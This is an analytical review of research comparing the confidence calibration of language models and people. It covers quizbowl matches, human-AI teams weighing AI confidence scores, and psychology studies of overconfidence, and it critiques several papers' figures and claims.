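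But the threshold affects how often a model buzzes when it is right. The GPT models needed a joint token probability of about 97% to buzz, and Mistral about 95%. With a lower threshold, all three would have buzzed on more of their right guesses and looked less "underconfident". The figure of under 45% depends on the researchers' threshold as well as the models, so we can't conclude from it that the models gave their right answers too little confidence.

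The researchers could also have given the models a better buzzer. In the writing interface, a small statistical model decided when GPT-3.5 would buzz, based on its confidence and features such as the position of the sentence. In the matches, the decision depended only on whether confidence passed a threshold. Rodriguez and colleagues had found years earlier that a buzzer trained on past questions did far better than a threshold with the same guesses. Using a threshold alone is a reasonable way to test whether raw confidence can be trusted, but it probably understates how well a system built on GPT-4 could have played.

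As a question went on, people became more likely to buzz on right guesses, while models became less likely. This finding is the basis for a further claim, that additional clues strengthen people's confidence but not the models'. But it doesn't show that the models' confidence failed to grow, because the calculation drops a question once the player has buzzed. Suppose a model has the right answer to 100 questions and buzzes at once on 40, leaving the 60 it was less confident about. If the next clue makes it confident enough to buzz on 12 of those, its buzz rate falls from 40% to 20%, even if its confidence rose on every question. People's buzz rate rose under the same method of counting, so the two sides did behave differently.

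People in the study only buzzed or stayed silent and never stated a probability, so the study can't show that people are "better calibrated" in the sense of matching stated percentages to results. Yet *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Chris Carroll, 2026), an article in the University of Maryland's magazine *Terp*, illustrates the finding with people who are 25% sure of a wrong answer and an AI that is 75% sure. The article also describes the people and AI as teammates, but they were opponents.

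On questions that experts wrote to be hard for models, all six models were too confident in some of their guesses. On the same kind of question, experienced players were better than the tested models at withholding wrong guesses while still giving right ones. The threshold can't explain this difference, but the choice of questions may explain some of it. GPT-4o's match results are a reason not to extend the finding to every comparison between a model and a human team.

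### Ninety per cent sure, 72.5% right

Newer evidence comes from the competition entry by Das and Provath, which buzzed only at 90% stated confidence or more but was right on 72.5% of its buzzes. (An appendix gives its tossup accuracy as 78.4% without explaining the difference. That is also well short of 90%.)

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Even with only 100 buzzes, a system that was right 90% of the time would almost never fall as low as 72.5%. The system buzzed on 94.2% of the questions, so about 26% of all questions ended with a wrong answer in which the model had at least 90% confidence. If its confidence had been accurate when it buzzed, the figure would have been at most about 9%.

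The developers chose the threshold after trying three on a small set of practice questions:

| Threshold | Share of buzzes that were right |
|---|---|
| 75% | 25% |
| 85% | 75% |
| 90% | 100% |

These percentages are so round that the set may have held only a handful of questions. A threshold that does best on so few questions will often do worse on a larger set, and here accuracy fell from 100% to 72.5%. Das and Provath write that the practice trends "largely transferred" to the competition, which seems overstated.

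The mistakes the developers describe look like real overconfidence. At lower thresholds the model confused Frodo with Bilbo, Nick Carraway with Jay Gatsby, and Mormonism with Catholicism. In each case it had found the right book or general topic but answered before any clue separated the candidates. The model was also too confident about isolated numbers. To prevent this, the developers instructed it to raise its confidence only if a named entity, an explicit formula or several independent clues supported the number. They report that this greatly reduced wrong buzzes in science, but give no figures from before and after the change.

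Even so, overconfidence at each clue may not explain the whole gap. A system that buzzes as soon as its confidence crosses a threshold can buzz at a moment when that confidence is too high. Das and Provath found that guesses with 80% to 85% confidence were often plausible answers that the model later replaced.

The paper doesn't report how often the model was right across all clues where it gave a confidence of 90% or more, including those after the system had buzzed. Accuracy of about 90% on those clues would suggest that the stopping rule caused the gap, while about 70% would suggest that the model was overconfident. The *GRACE* scores cover every clue, so the stopping rule can't affect them, and they still show overconfidence in six other models. Some of the gap here is therefore probably due to overconfidence, but it seems unlikely that the model was overconfident by the full 17.5 points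 at a typical clue.

The cause makes little difference to a teammate or opponent listening to the system. When the system buzzed with a reported confidence of 90%, its answer had closer to a 70% chance of being right.

The result is weaker as a comparison with people. In this evaluation, QANTA compared the system's buzzes with recorded human ones rather than testing it against live opponents, who can learn that a system is rash and wait for it to make a mistake. The paper also doesn't report how accurate human buzzes were on the same questions. Those questions may again have favoured people, since QANTA asked its 2026 writers for material that was difficult for AI but solvable by human experts.

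Two other figures in the paper are easy to misread as results against people. Das and Provath report a "win rate" of 71.1%, which they define as the share of questions on which the system beat the average of the other participants. QANTA's leaderboard manual defines it as how often a system answers correctly before its human opponent does. The paper also states that human participants accepted the system's bonus answers 33.8% of the time, but according to the manual, GPT-4o-mini accepted them, standing in for a person.

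The entry led the overall table with 0.402 points, ahead of 0.377 for the next system in the leaderboard's later standings. Another competitor had a slightly higher tossup score, 0.246 compared with 0.238. The leading entry used a single small model without retrieval, and its designers put nearly all their effort into prompts and rules, so the result mainly reflects how that model behaves when carefully instructed. The model was no longer among OpenAI's best when the competition took place, and a stronger one might have done better.

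### Matches since *GRACE*

More recent quizbowl results are better evidence of knowledge than of judgement, because the reported figures don't show how confident either side was when it was wrong. According to Carroll, four former *Jeopardy!* champions beat a computer system 190–160 in May 2019. In a separate demonstration match, a version of the QANTA system led three of Boyd-Graber's former students 475–185. On questions from a recent study, AI answered 70% correctly and people about 55%.

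The organisers have also moved away from direct contests. In 2025, people and AI systems played on the same teams, as Gor and colleagues describe. For tournaments planned for June 27 and 28, 2026, however, QANTA's *Human Teams* invited people to play with an AI partner against other such pairs, people without an AI partner, and AI systems without human help. Matches between the last two groups would come closest to repeating *GRACE* with newer models.

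*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, a Japanese comparison from November 2025, used a much larger pool of human players. It took questions from a popular mobile quiz game in which players can buzz before the question ends, along with the share of players who had answered each one correctly. It then gave language models only part of each question to simulate an early buzz. The comparison can show whether people and models struggle with the same questions, but not who judged their own answers better, because the game's records don't include how sure the players were.

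## When people play alongside models, is the models' stated confidence any use?

On every bonus question in the 2025 tournaments, players could see how confident their AI teammates were. They seldom chose an answer because of that confidence, and when they did, they were right only about half the time. They were right much more often when they relied on their own knowledge or on agreement between two AI systems.

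### How the mixed teams played

Gor and colleagues recorded 24 games over the two tournaments, each with 20 tossups and 20 three-part bonuses. The 23 human players averaged just over three years of competitive experience and formed nine teams. The 16 AI systems, eight in each tournament, came from an open competition. Some used a single model, while others used up to four, for example one to propose an answer, one to check it and one to set the confidence. The systems' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%.

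Players knew nothing about the systems at first. In the in-person tournament, the lowest-scoring team picked its AI teammates first and the highest-scoring team picked last. The order then reversed, so the highest-scoring team picked twice in a row. Online, the two opposing teams drafted before each game, so that no system played on both sides. Teams seem to have learned which systems were good. The rank correlation between how early they drafted a system and how many points it earned was 0.76 in person and 0.57 online, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With only eight systems in each tournament, the online figure could be due to chance.

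On each part of a bonus, the human players first conferred and gave a guess without help. They then saw an answer, a confidence score and a short explanation from each of their two AI teammates, and gave a final answer. The researchers recorded both answers, so they could compare the same team on the same question before and after seeing the AI suggestions. But only the final answer scored points, so players had little reason to work hard on the first one.

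### Muting a teammate that buzzes too soon

On tossups, 20.0% of human buzzes were wrong, compared with 29.4% of AI buzzes. The gap is in the same direction as the results of the player survey that Sung and colleagues ran for the *GRACE* benchmark. The true gap may be larger, because teams muted AI players they distrusted, and those that kept buzzing were disproportionately ones that had earned some trust.

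An AI player with this record still gains points on average. If every wrong buzz loses 5 points, an AI buzz was worth 0.706 × 10 − 0.294 × 5 = 5.6 points, and a human buzz 7. But this calculation omits the points that teammates could have scored. If a human teammate would have known the answer one sentence later, a wrong AI buzz leaves the team 15 points worse off, and a right one only keeps the opponents from answering first.

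To find out whether muting helped, Gor and colleagues estimated how many tossup points a team would have scored with its AI players muted and with them active at each of the 20 opportunities to mute them in a game. They compared the team's actual result with the results of never muting and of muting at the best possible moment with perfect foresight. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by never muting. The exception was a strong human team that muted too readily and lost AI buzzes it could have used.

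Teams captured 79% of the points that perfect muting would have gained them. For example, a team that would have scored 40 points without muting and 60 with perfect muting would score about 56 at that rate.

These estimates are uncertain, as the researchers acknowledge, because nobody knows whether a human teammate would have got the question right when an AI player buzzed early and wrong. Removing the buzz saves at least the 5-point penalty, so it would have helped the team, but by an unknown amount. The same uncertainty affects correct AI buzzes, because a human might have answered a few words later. The calculation also leaves out bonuses, which can be worth up to 30 more points to whoever wins the tossup. Players who know that their AI teammate is silent may also wait longer before buzzing, and replaying the recorded game can't capture that.

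The figures on timing are inconsistent. Gor and colleagues report that 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, 9% came exactly on time, and 18% came too early, by an average of 9.8 questions. They also report that the average decision came 3.4 questions too early. But the early decisions could make the overall average at most 0.18 × 9.8, or about 1.8, questions early, and the late ones would reduce that. The reported average must therefore be wrong, though most teams may well have muted late.

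### What the AI answers added

Bonuses gave the teams much more from their AI teammates:

| Answer | Share right |
|---|---|
| Human team before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI teammates, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI teammate on each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Any of the human or AI answers | 81.2% |
| Final team answer | 81.7% |

The teams' final answers were right slightly more often than if they had picked a correct first answer whenever there was one, because they sometimes worked out a new answer. They did so in 5.5% of the cases where all the first answers were wrong.

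The size of the improvement depends on the questions. About 45% of the bonus questions were at least 20 percentage points harder for people than for the AI systems, and only 11% were that much harder for the AI systems. The bonus questions therefore favoured the AI systems much more than the *GRACE* tossups did. In about half of all cases, the human team had no answer or wasn't confident in its answer, and it then took an AI answer 96.3% of the time. Much of the gain came from these cases, which require little judgement about whom to believe.

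### How teams chose between answers

One of the researchers, an experienced tournament player, watched the recordings and noted why each team settled on its answer. In the paper's main text, confidence scores account for 2.2% of decisions, and 52.3% of those were right. An appendix breaks down 682 revised answers more fully, all from cases where the team had a real choice and at least one answer on offer was right. Its figures differ slightly, and I have no reason to prefer either version.

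 The counts below follow from the appendix's percentages:

| Reason for the choice | Decisions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| The two AI teammates agreed | 375 | 100% |
| Players' own knowledge | 231 | 90.9% |
| An AI explanation | 30 | 83.3% |
| No clear reason | 22 | 50.0% |
| An AI system's reputation | 13 | 69.2% |
| An AI system's stated confidence | 11 | 54.5% |

Teams got six of these 11 decisions right, but 11 is too few to estimate the success rate precisely. It could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Teams also probably turned to the confidence scores when they knew nothing about the subject and the explanations didn't help, so these may have been the hardest choices.

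A better test would take every case where the two AI teammates disagreed and one was right, and count how often the right one was more confident. Gor and colleagues have released the confidence scores, so anyone could run this test. They state that confidence is useful within a single system but not across systems, though they give no calibration scores for the 16 systems.

The perfect record for agreement is also partly a result of how cases were selected. The table excludes cases where both AI teammates and the human team were all wrong. Agreement could therefore fail only if a team gave up a right answer for a wrong one that the two systems shared, and the appendix contains no such case. Outside the table, AI systems do agree on wrong answers. QANTA describes a tossup about Magritte on which people often arrived at "apple" midway through, while several AI systems settled on answers such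 as "skull".

### Why 93% can be worth less than 87%

One bonus asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. Boron is number 5 and fluorine number 9, so the answer is number 7, nitrogen. The human team guessed nitrogen. An AI teammate called RodeRunner used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other AI teammate, Magicarp, answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The team kept nitrogen and won 10 points. It would have missed them if it had gone with the more confident AI.

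Even if both systems had been perfectly calibrated, their disagreement would have made each answer much less certain than its score. Suppose they make mistakes independently. Before anyone compares the answers, the chance that RodeRunner is right and Magicarp wrong is 0.93 × 0.13 = 0.121. The chance of the reverse is 0.07 × 0.87 = 0.061, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.07 × 0.13 = 0.009. They can't both be right, so these three possibilities must share the whole probability. The first row below gives the result, and the second shows what happens if RodeRunner's answers at 93% confidence are really right only 75% of the time:

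| RodeRunner's true accuracy at 93% confidence | Carbon right | Nitrogen right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| 75% | 28% | 63% | 9% |

When confidence scores are calibrated, the odds are two to one in favour of the answer with the higher score. Overstating confidence by 18 points, about the size of the gap in Das and Provath's entry, reverses those odds.

This can happen even if each system is good at telling its own right answers from its wrong ones. One system might give its doubtful answers 93% and its safe ones 99%, while another gives its doubtful answers 60% and its safe ones 87%. Both sets of scores are useful to someone who knows the system, but a team that always follows the higher number will choose the first system's answer every time. Gor and colleagues recommend putting all systems on a common scale, which would mean replacing each score with how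 often that system has been right when it gave that score in the past.

### When teams ignored good advice

Gor and colleagues call it *under-reliance* when a team is wrong, at least one AI teammate has the right answer, and the team keeps its own. This happened in 3.9% of 998 opportunities, or about 39 times. *Over-reliance* means giving up a right answer for a wrong AI one, which happened in 1.7% of 666 cases, or about 11 times. (The two totals add up to 1,664, although the paper reports only 1,440 bonus responses, so the counts need some caution.)

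The low rate of over-reliance overstates how well teams resisted bad advice, because in at least 359 of the 666 cases both AI teammates agreed with the team's right answer. In the 62 cases where neither supported the right answer, teams abandoned it eight times (12.9%).

Teams were most likely to reject good advice when one AI teammate shared their mistake and the other had the right answer. This happened only 31 times, but teams kept their wrong answer in 20 of them (64.5%). Those 20 cases were about half of all missed opportunities. When the players had been confident in their first guess, they kept it in 17 of 21 cases.

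Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but the teams may have been following a sensible rule: keep an answer if one AI teammate agrees with it. The appendix's counts imply at least 183 cases in which the human team was right, one AI teammate agreed and the other didn't. The rule failed in the 31 cases above. So when the AI teammates split and either the team or the dissenting system was right, the team was right at least 86% of the time. A well-calibrated confidence score from the dissenting system would have been most useful in these splits, because it could have helped the team decide when to make an exception.

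QANTA's results page describes two cases in which AI suggestions seem to have misled teams. When the answer was Luxembourg City, teams that had discussed Luxembourg moved towards AI suggestions such as Bonn and Brussels. On a question about Bruegel's *Peasant Wedding*, the answer was bowls. The players were already considering pies, and their AI teammates suggested pies and loaves of bread. QANTA lists this as AI misleading people, but it looks more like the AI teammates reinforced a mistake the players were already making.

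Explanations could also outweigh confidence. On one bonus, Magicarp gave the same answer as the players with 95% confidence, and another system gave a different answer with 80% confidence. A player trusted the second system more because it cited the question, and the team switched to its answer, which was right. Across the tournaments, explanations that cited particular clues helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

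Players didn't always respond to the features that indicated a correct answer, though. Whether an explanation contained quotation marks predicted with 70% accuracy which explanation a team would choose, but it was a weak sign that the answer was right. Ratings of how well an explanation showed an understanding of the question predicted correctness with 76% accuracy. But GPT-4o supplied those ratings, and it may have rated some explanations highly because it recognised the right answer. A player who didn't know the answer might have been less able to judge correctness from the explanations.

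### The 2026 tournament

QANTA doesn't appear to have published results from the live games planned for June 2026, so those games can't yet show whether newer systems are better teammates.

The QANTA leaderboard offers a partial substitute, with GPT-4o-mini in place of the human teammate. One entry, apparently built on a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, got 16.7% of bonus parts right. Its score of 18.0% on the leaderboard's calibration measure implies an average confidence of at least 78% on its wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini still adopted its answers about half the time, and was 27 points less accurate with its help than alone. The stronger entries improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about 16 points. A person might have stopped listening to the weak entry much sooner, but the result shows how much harm high confidence can do when a teammate has no record to check it against.

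### What people infer from a model's wording

Most people who use a chatbot see no confidence score and have to judge from the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well they do this. Across several experiments, 301 people read questions with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and kept hidden. The table gives the AUROC for each, where 0.5 is chance:

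| Model | Model's hidden confidence | People's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities contained useful information about which answers were right, but very little of it reached the people reading those answers. People also overestimated the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may be partly responsible, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would expect too much of it on such a set. The choice of questions can't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because that ability doesn't depend on the average level of their estimates.

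In a second set of experiments, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and varied the explanations' length. People gave lower estimates when the wording was doubtful. They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, though the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's hidden confidence. In these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful helps most when the reader has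 another source of answers, as a quizbowl team does with its own knowledge and a second AI teammate.

Showing people a model's confidence can also cause problems. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of participants who worked with an overconfident AI noticed its overconfidence. They misused its advice 41% of the time, versus 28% in a comparison group. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that displaying an AI's confidence reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance.

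Calibrated confidence may not lead to the best decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), people gave more accurate final answers after seeing advice that the researchers had deliberately made uncalibrated. The AI was right 78% to 90% of the time on the four tasks, and the gains were larger where it was more accurate. Exaggerating the AI's confidence can help if people tend to ignore good advice, but it would do harm on questions that the AI usually gets wrong.

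### What AI answers do to people's own confidence

A model's answer can also change how sure people are of themselves. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model. The researchers had chosen questions that would mislead the model, so its advice was almost always wrong.

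In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people with access to it. A repeat of the experiment used stored AI answers to rule out technical failures, and the rates were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, people saw the advice without asking for it, and the effect was just as strong.

Only the third experiment, with 812 people, measured confidence. Half of the participants had money at stake, gaining 10 cents for a right answer and losing 10 cents for a wrong one:

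| Condition | Average confidence | Correct answers | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 29.6% | 28% | +2 points |
| AI, no money | 75.9% | 10% | +66 points |
| No AI, money | 37.7% | 33% | +5 points |
| AI, money | 73.5% | 17% | +57 points |

People's confidence was close to their accuracy without AI, but with it they became far more confident and far less accurate. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are only approximate because the 0-to-100 scale didn't explicitly ask for a probability. When money was at stake, people lost an average of about 6.4 cents per question with AI and about 1.3 cents without it, although declining to answer would have cost nothing.

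Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose chatbot is usually right could reasonably trust it on a question about a film, and couldn't know that researchers had picked the question to fool it. The experiments show how completely people can adopt a model's mistakes when they have no warning, but not that their trust would be unreasonable in ordinary use. Several newer models were often right on five of the six questions, so the same people might have done well with one of those.

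The quizbowl players had an advantage over these participants because a moderator ruled on each final answer straight away. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much such feedback matters. People discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant that, depending on the group, argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%, so they had not learned whether to trust their assistant.

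Trust in the assistants started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. The tournament teams seem to have learned similarly. When their AI teammates disagreed, teams' success at picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. Each round had its own theme, so some of the rise may reflect easier choices, but the players were not just following whichever system sounded more confident.

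## Are models more overconfident than people in other question-answering tests?

In most studies that gave models and people the same questions, the models were more overconfident. GPT-4o in particular overestimated its answers by far more than people did. Anthropic's Claude models did better, and one of them often underestimated its answers. The people in these studies were mostly recruited online and paid a few dollars, and were not practised quiz players. The models all date from 2022 to early 2025.

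### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists were measuring this in people long before language models existed. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people general knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People also stated the chance, from 50% to 100%, that they had picked the right answer. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, they were right only 70% to 85% of the time when they were completely sure. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) give these figures as typical of the research up to then:

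| Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 60% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 100% | 80% |

People trusted their own certainty enough to bet money on it. Some of this overconfidence probably arose because the researchers chose surprising questions, as with the trivia sets that Juslin and colleagues examined.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, complained that psychologists were using one word for three things:

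- *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did. A student who believes she got five questions right, but got three, has overestimated her score.
- *Overplacement* is thinking you did better compared with others than you did, such as believing you came top of the class when half of it beat you.
- *Overprecision* is being too sure of a figure. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, such ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

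These can point in opposite directions. Moore and Healy argue that people have an imperfect sense of their own score and an even poorer one of other people's, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand:

estimate = expected score + *w* × (true score − expected score)

Here *w* is between 0 and 1, and is lower for other people's scores than for one's own. Suppose everyone expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is very hard and everyone gets 1. With a *w* of 0.75 for themselves and 0.5 for others, people estimate their own score at 2 and everyone else's at 3. They overestimate their own scores but still believe they did worse than average.

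The quizbowl evidence concerns overestimation of the chance that an answer is right. Moore and Healy point out that confidence in a single answer can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur also overestimates their chance of being right. Asking people to estimate their total score can separate the two. For example, a student who is far too certain that she failed a test she passed is overprecise but underestimates her score.

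### The same yes-or-no questions for models and people

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*. To get questions whose answers the models were unlikely to have memorised, they used a program that combined facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, by logical rules. For example, if a person is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, the person is in Japan. GPT-4o then turned each result into a question beginning "Is it true that". Five models answered 10,000 of these questions, explained their reasoning and gave the probability that they were right.

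For the human comparison, the researchers picked 2,000 questions and checked by hand that none was ambiguous. People recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, answered ten each. These are the results on those 2,000 questions:

| | Share right | Average confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | +60 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | +26 |
| o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model) | 81% | 96% | +15 |
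| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | +24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | +33 |
| People | 66% | 70% | +4 |

The paper's headline figure, that models overestimate their accuracy by 20 to 60 points, is for all 10,000 questions. On that full set, o1 overestimated its accuracy by 22 points.

GPT-4o and the human sample are the best pair to compare. They answered questions from the same set and were about equally accurate, so they had about the same room to be overconfident. Yet the gap between confidence and accuracy was more than six times as large for GPT-4o as for the human sample.

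Some of the models' error may come from the questions. GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss, so something must have steered it to the wrong answer. The better models were also more accurate on the hand-checked questions than on the full set. GPT-4o improved from 63% to 68% and o1 from 73% to 81%, while both models' confidence hardly changed. Unclear questions or errors in the answer key could explain this, and they would make a model look overconfident when it had answered sensibly.

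People also had a reason to report their confidence honestly. After each answer was in, the payment rule worked like this: a computer drew a random number between 0 and 1. If the number was below the person's stated confidence, the person won a prize for a right answer. Otherwise, the person won with a probability equal to the number. For someone who states confidence *c* and has a true chance *p* of being right, the chance of winning is

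*cp* + (1 − *c*²) ÷ 2

which is highest when *c* equals *p*. The models got a plain request for a probability.

The researchers left out 43 of the 588 participants because those 43 seldom reported confidence of 50% or more, which makes little sense on a yes-or-no question. Leaving them out made people look more overconfident. With everyone included, confidence averaged about 67% and accuracy about 65%, an even smaller gap.

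### Why the models' gap grew as their confidence fell

When people said they were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. The difference appeared at lower confidence. Sun and colleagues fitted a straight line to accuracy at each confidence level, and those lines give these approximate figures:

| | Right when 100% sure | Right when 90% sure | Gap at 100% | Gap at 90% |
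|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 54% | 20 | 36 |
| o1 | 86% | 58% | 14 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 68% | 17 | 22 |
| People | 81% | 76% | 19 | 14 |

Let *a* be accuracy at full confidence, and *g* the slope of the line, meaning the number of points by which accuracy falls for each point of lost confidence. At confidence *c*, the gap is

(1 − *a*) + (*g* − 1)(1 − *c*)

The gap grows as confidence falls if *g* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The slope was about 2.6 for GPT-4o, 2.8 for o1 and 0.5 for people. When people said they were 50% confident, they were right 54% of the time, so by that point they were slightly underconfident.

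Sun and colleagues call this a stark case of the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, in which the people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most because they don't know enough to see their mistakes. They suggest that a person who reads the name of a Roman emperor may realise that she knows little Roman history, while a model can't detect what its training left out. This explanation is possible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

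The label also fits badly because the Dunning-Kruger effect is a difference between weak and strong performers, while this analysis compares a single model's more and less confident answers. By Sun and colleagues' measure, the effect is strongest in GPT-4o and o1, the two most accurate models, which is the reverse of what the name implies. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) calls this result an "inverted" Dunning-Kruger pattern. The first table looks much more like the original effect, because GPT-3.5 was the least accurate model and had by far the largest gap.

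A steep slope may only mean that a model reports confidence within a narrow range. Nearly all of GPT-4o's confidence ratings were close to 94%. A difference of one standard deviation in its confidence (about 5 points) went with a difference of roughly 14 points in accuracy. For people, one standard deviation was 20 points and went with a difference of about 10 points in accuracy. On this rough measure, GPT-4o's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as people's did, though neither did it well. The percentages GPT-4o reported were miscalibrated, but someone with a record of its past answers could correct them.

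The yes-or-no format limited people's overconfidence when they were unsure. Someone who guesses will be right about half the time, so it is hard to be overconfident while reporting 50% confidence. Nearly 35% of the human answers came with exactly that confidence. On the rest, people averaged about 81% confidence and were right about 72% of the time, so they were roughly 8 points overconfident when they thought they knew something. That is twice their overall overconfidence, but still far below GPT-4o's 26 points.

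### How the models' answers affected people

Sun and colleagues then showed model answers to some people in a new group. Each person answered ten questions and stated their confidence, then could revise both. Before revising, some saw nothing new, some saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1, and some saw the answer with the model's stated confidence.

| What people saw | Right, before → after | Confidence, before → after |
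|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% → 65.2% | 68.1% → 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0% → 69.0% | 66.7% → 77.7% |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4% → 69.9% | 68.5% → 84.5% |

People who saw the model's answer were 5.6 points more accurate than the first group and 4.2 points more overconfident. For those who also saw the model's confidence, the differences were about 7 and 7.6 points. Seeing the model's confidence therefore made people more confident without making them significantly more accurate.

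People who were unsure at first gained the most accuracy, up to 11.9 points, but also the most overconfidence, up to 14.1 points. Those who were already confident hardly changed. People also failed to use the small differences in the models' confidence. Answers that a model gave with 80% to 90% confidence didn't make people more accurate, but still raised their overconfidence by 13 to 16 points. Most people presumably take 85% as high confidence, and nobody had told them that, from these models, it was almost a reason to doubt the answer.

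### Estimating a score before and after playing

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from five tasks. In the first two, people and chatbots predicted American football games and Oscar winners. People slightly underestimated their accuracy on football and overestimated it on the Oscars by about 7 points. GPT-3.5 estimated its football accuracy almost exactly, and Google's Gemini was exactly right, on average, about its Oscar accuracy.

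The other three tasks are closer to a quiz. In one, players identified quick sketches, as in Pictionary. Another used trivia that would be hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. The last asked about an unnamed university, including which of its sports teams had better grades. Everyone estimated their total score after a few practice questions and again after finishing, so these studies measure overestimation separately from overprecision.

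The table shows estimated minus actual score as a percentage of the questions, before and after the main round:

| | Drawings | Trivia | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4 / +2 | −2 / −8 | +8 / +4 |
| ChatGPT | +4 / +18 | +15 / +15 | +21 / +22 |
| Gemini | +46 / +67 | +22 / +30 | +4 / +12 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | −9 / −5 | −1 / +3 |
| Claude Haiku | not tested | +7 / +2 | +13 / +11 |

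Gemini recognised fewer than one of the 20 drawings on average, but afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14 right.

People estimated their own scores more accurately after playing than before on the drawings and, less clearly, on the university questions. But in the trivia game, people who had been about right beforehand became too pessimistic, and put their score below the 11 out of 22 expected from coin tosses. Claude Haiku, the smaller of the two Claude models, improved on both tasks it attempted, while ChatGPT and Gemini generally stayed as overconfident as before or got worse. These results don't quite support Carnegie Mellon University's article about the study, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which reports that only people seemed able to adjust their expectations after playing. Cash and colleagues suggest that people can draw on how hard a task felt, which a chatbot can't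 do.

The paper also concludes that the chatbots judged their scores slightly better than people overall. This differs from the table because it is based on the average size of each player's error, whether too high or too low. Before the trivia game, people's estimates were right on average because the high and low ones balanced out, but a typical person was wrong by 3.5 questions. Claude Sonnet was wrong by 2.2, nearly always too low. By this measure, the chatbots did better than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, about the same in four and worse in seven.

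This measure favours a chatbot that gives similar answers every time. Someone who guesses on all 22 trivia questions, and correctly expects to get 11 right, will still misestimate their score by nearly two questions on average because of luck. One chatbot's answers are much more alike across repeated conversations, so its scores vary less. The researchers acknowledge that 100 conversations with the same model aren't independent in the way 100 people are.

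People scored 52% on the trivia and 51% on the university questions, where guessing would get 50%, so these two tests mostly show whether people realised they were guessing. On the trivia, people's confidence was no better than chance at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.50, compared with 0.65 for Claude Sonnet and 0.57 for ChatGPT. On the drawings, where people knew many of the answers, their AUROC was 0.79 and ChatGPT's was 0.76.

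### Difficulty and borrowed identities

People greatly lower their estimates of their own scores when a quiz is very hard, but not quite enough. Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On the easy quizzes, the students scored 8.9 on average and thought they had scored 8.6. On the hard ones, they scored 0.7 and thought they had scored 1.5.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, compared these students with three models. The models answered multiple-choice science questions in groups of ten, from high school to doctoral level, and in one version of the test estimated how many they had got right. On the hardest physics questions, Claude 3 Sonnet was right 24% of the time, and its calibration error implies that it estimated about 90%. GPT-4o did better. It got 39% of the hardest chemistry questions right and estimated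 about 70%. Across all subjects, the average ECE was 18 points for GPT-4o and 39 for Claude. (The paper's column of averages has the two models the wrong way round.)

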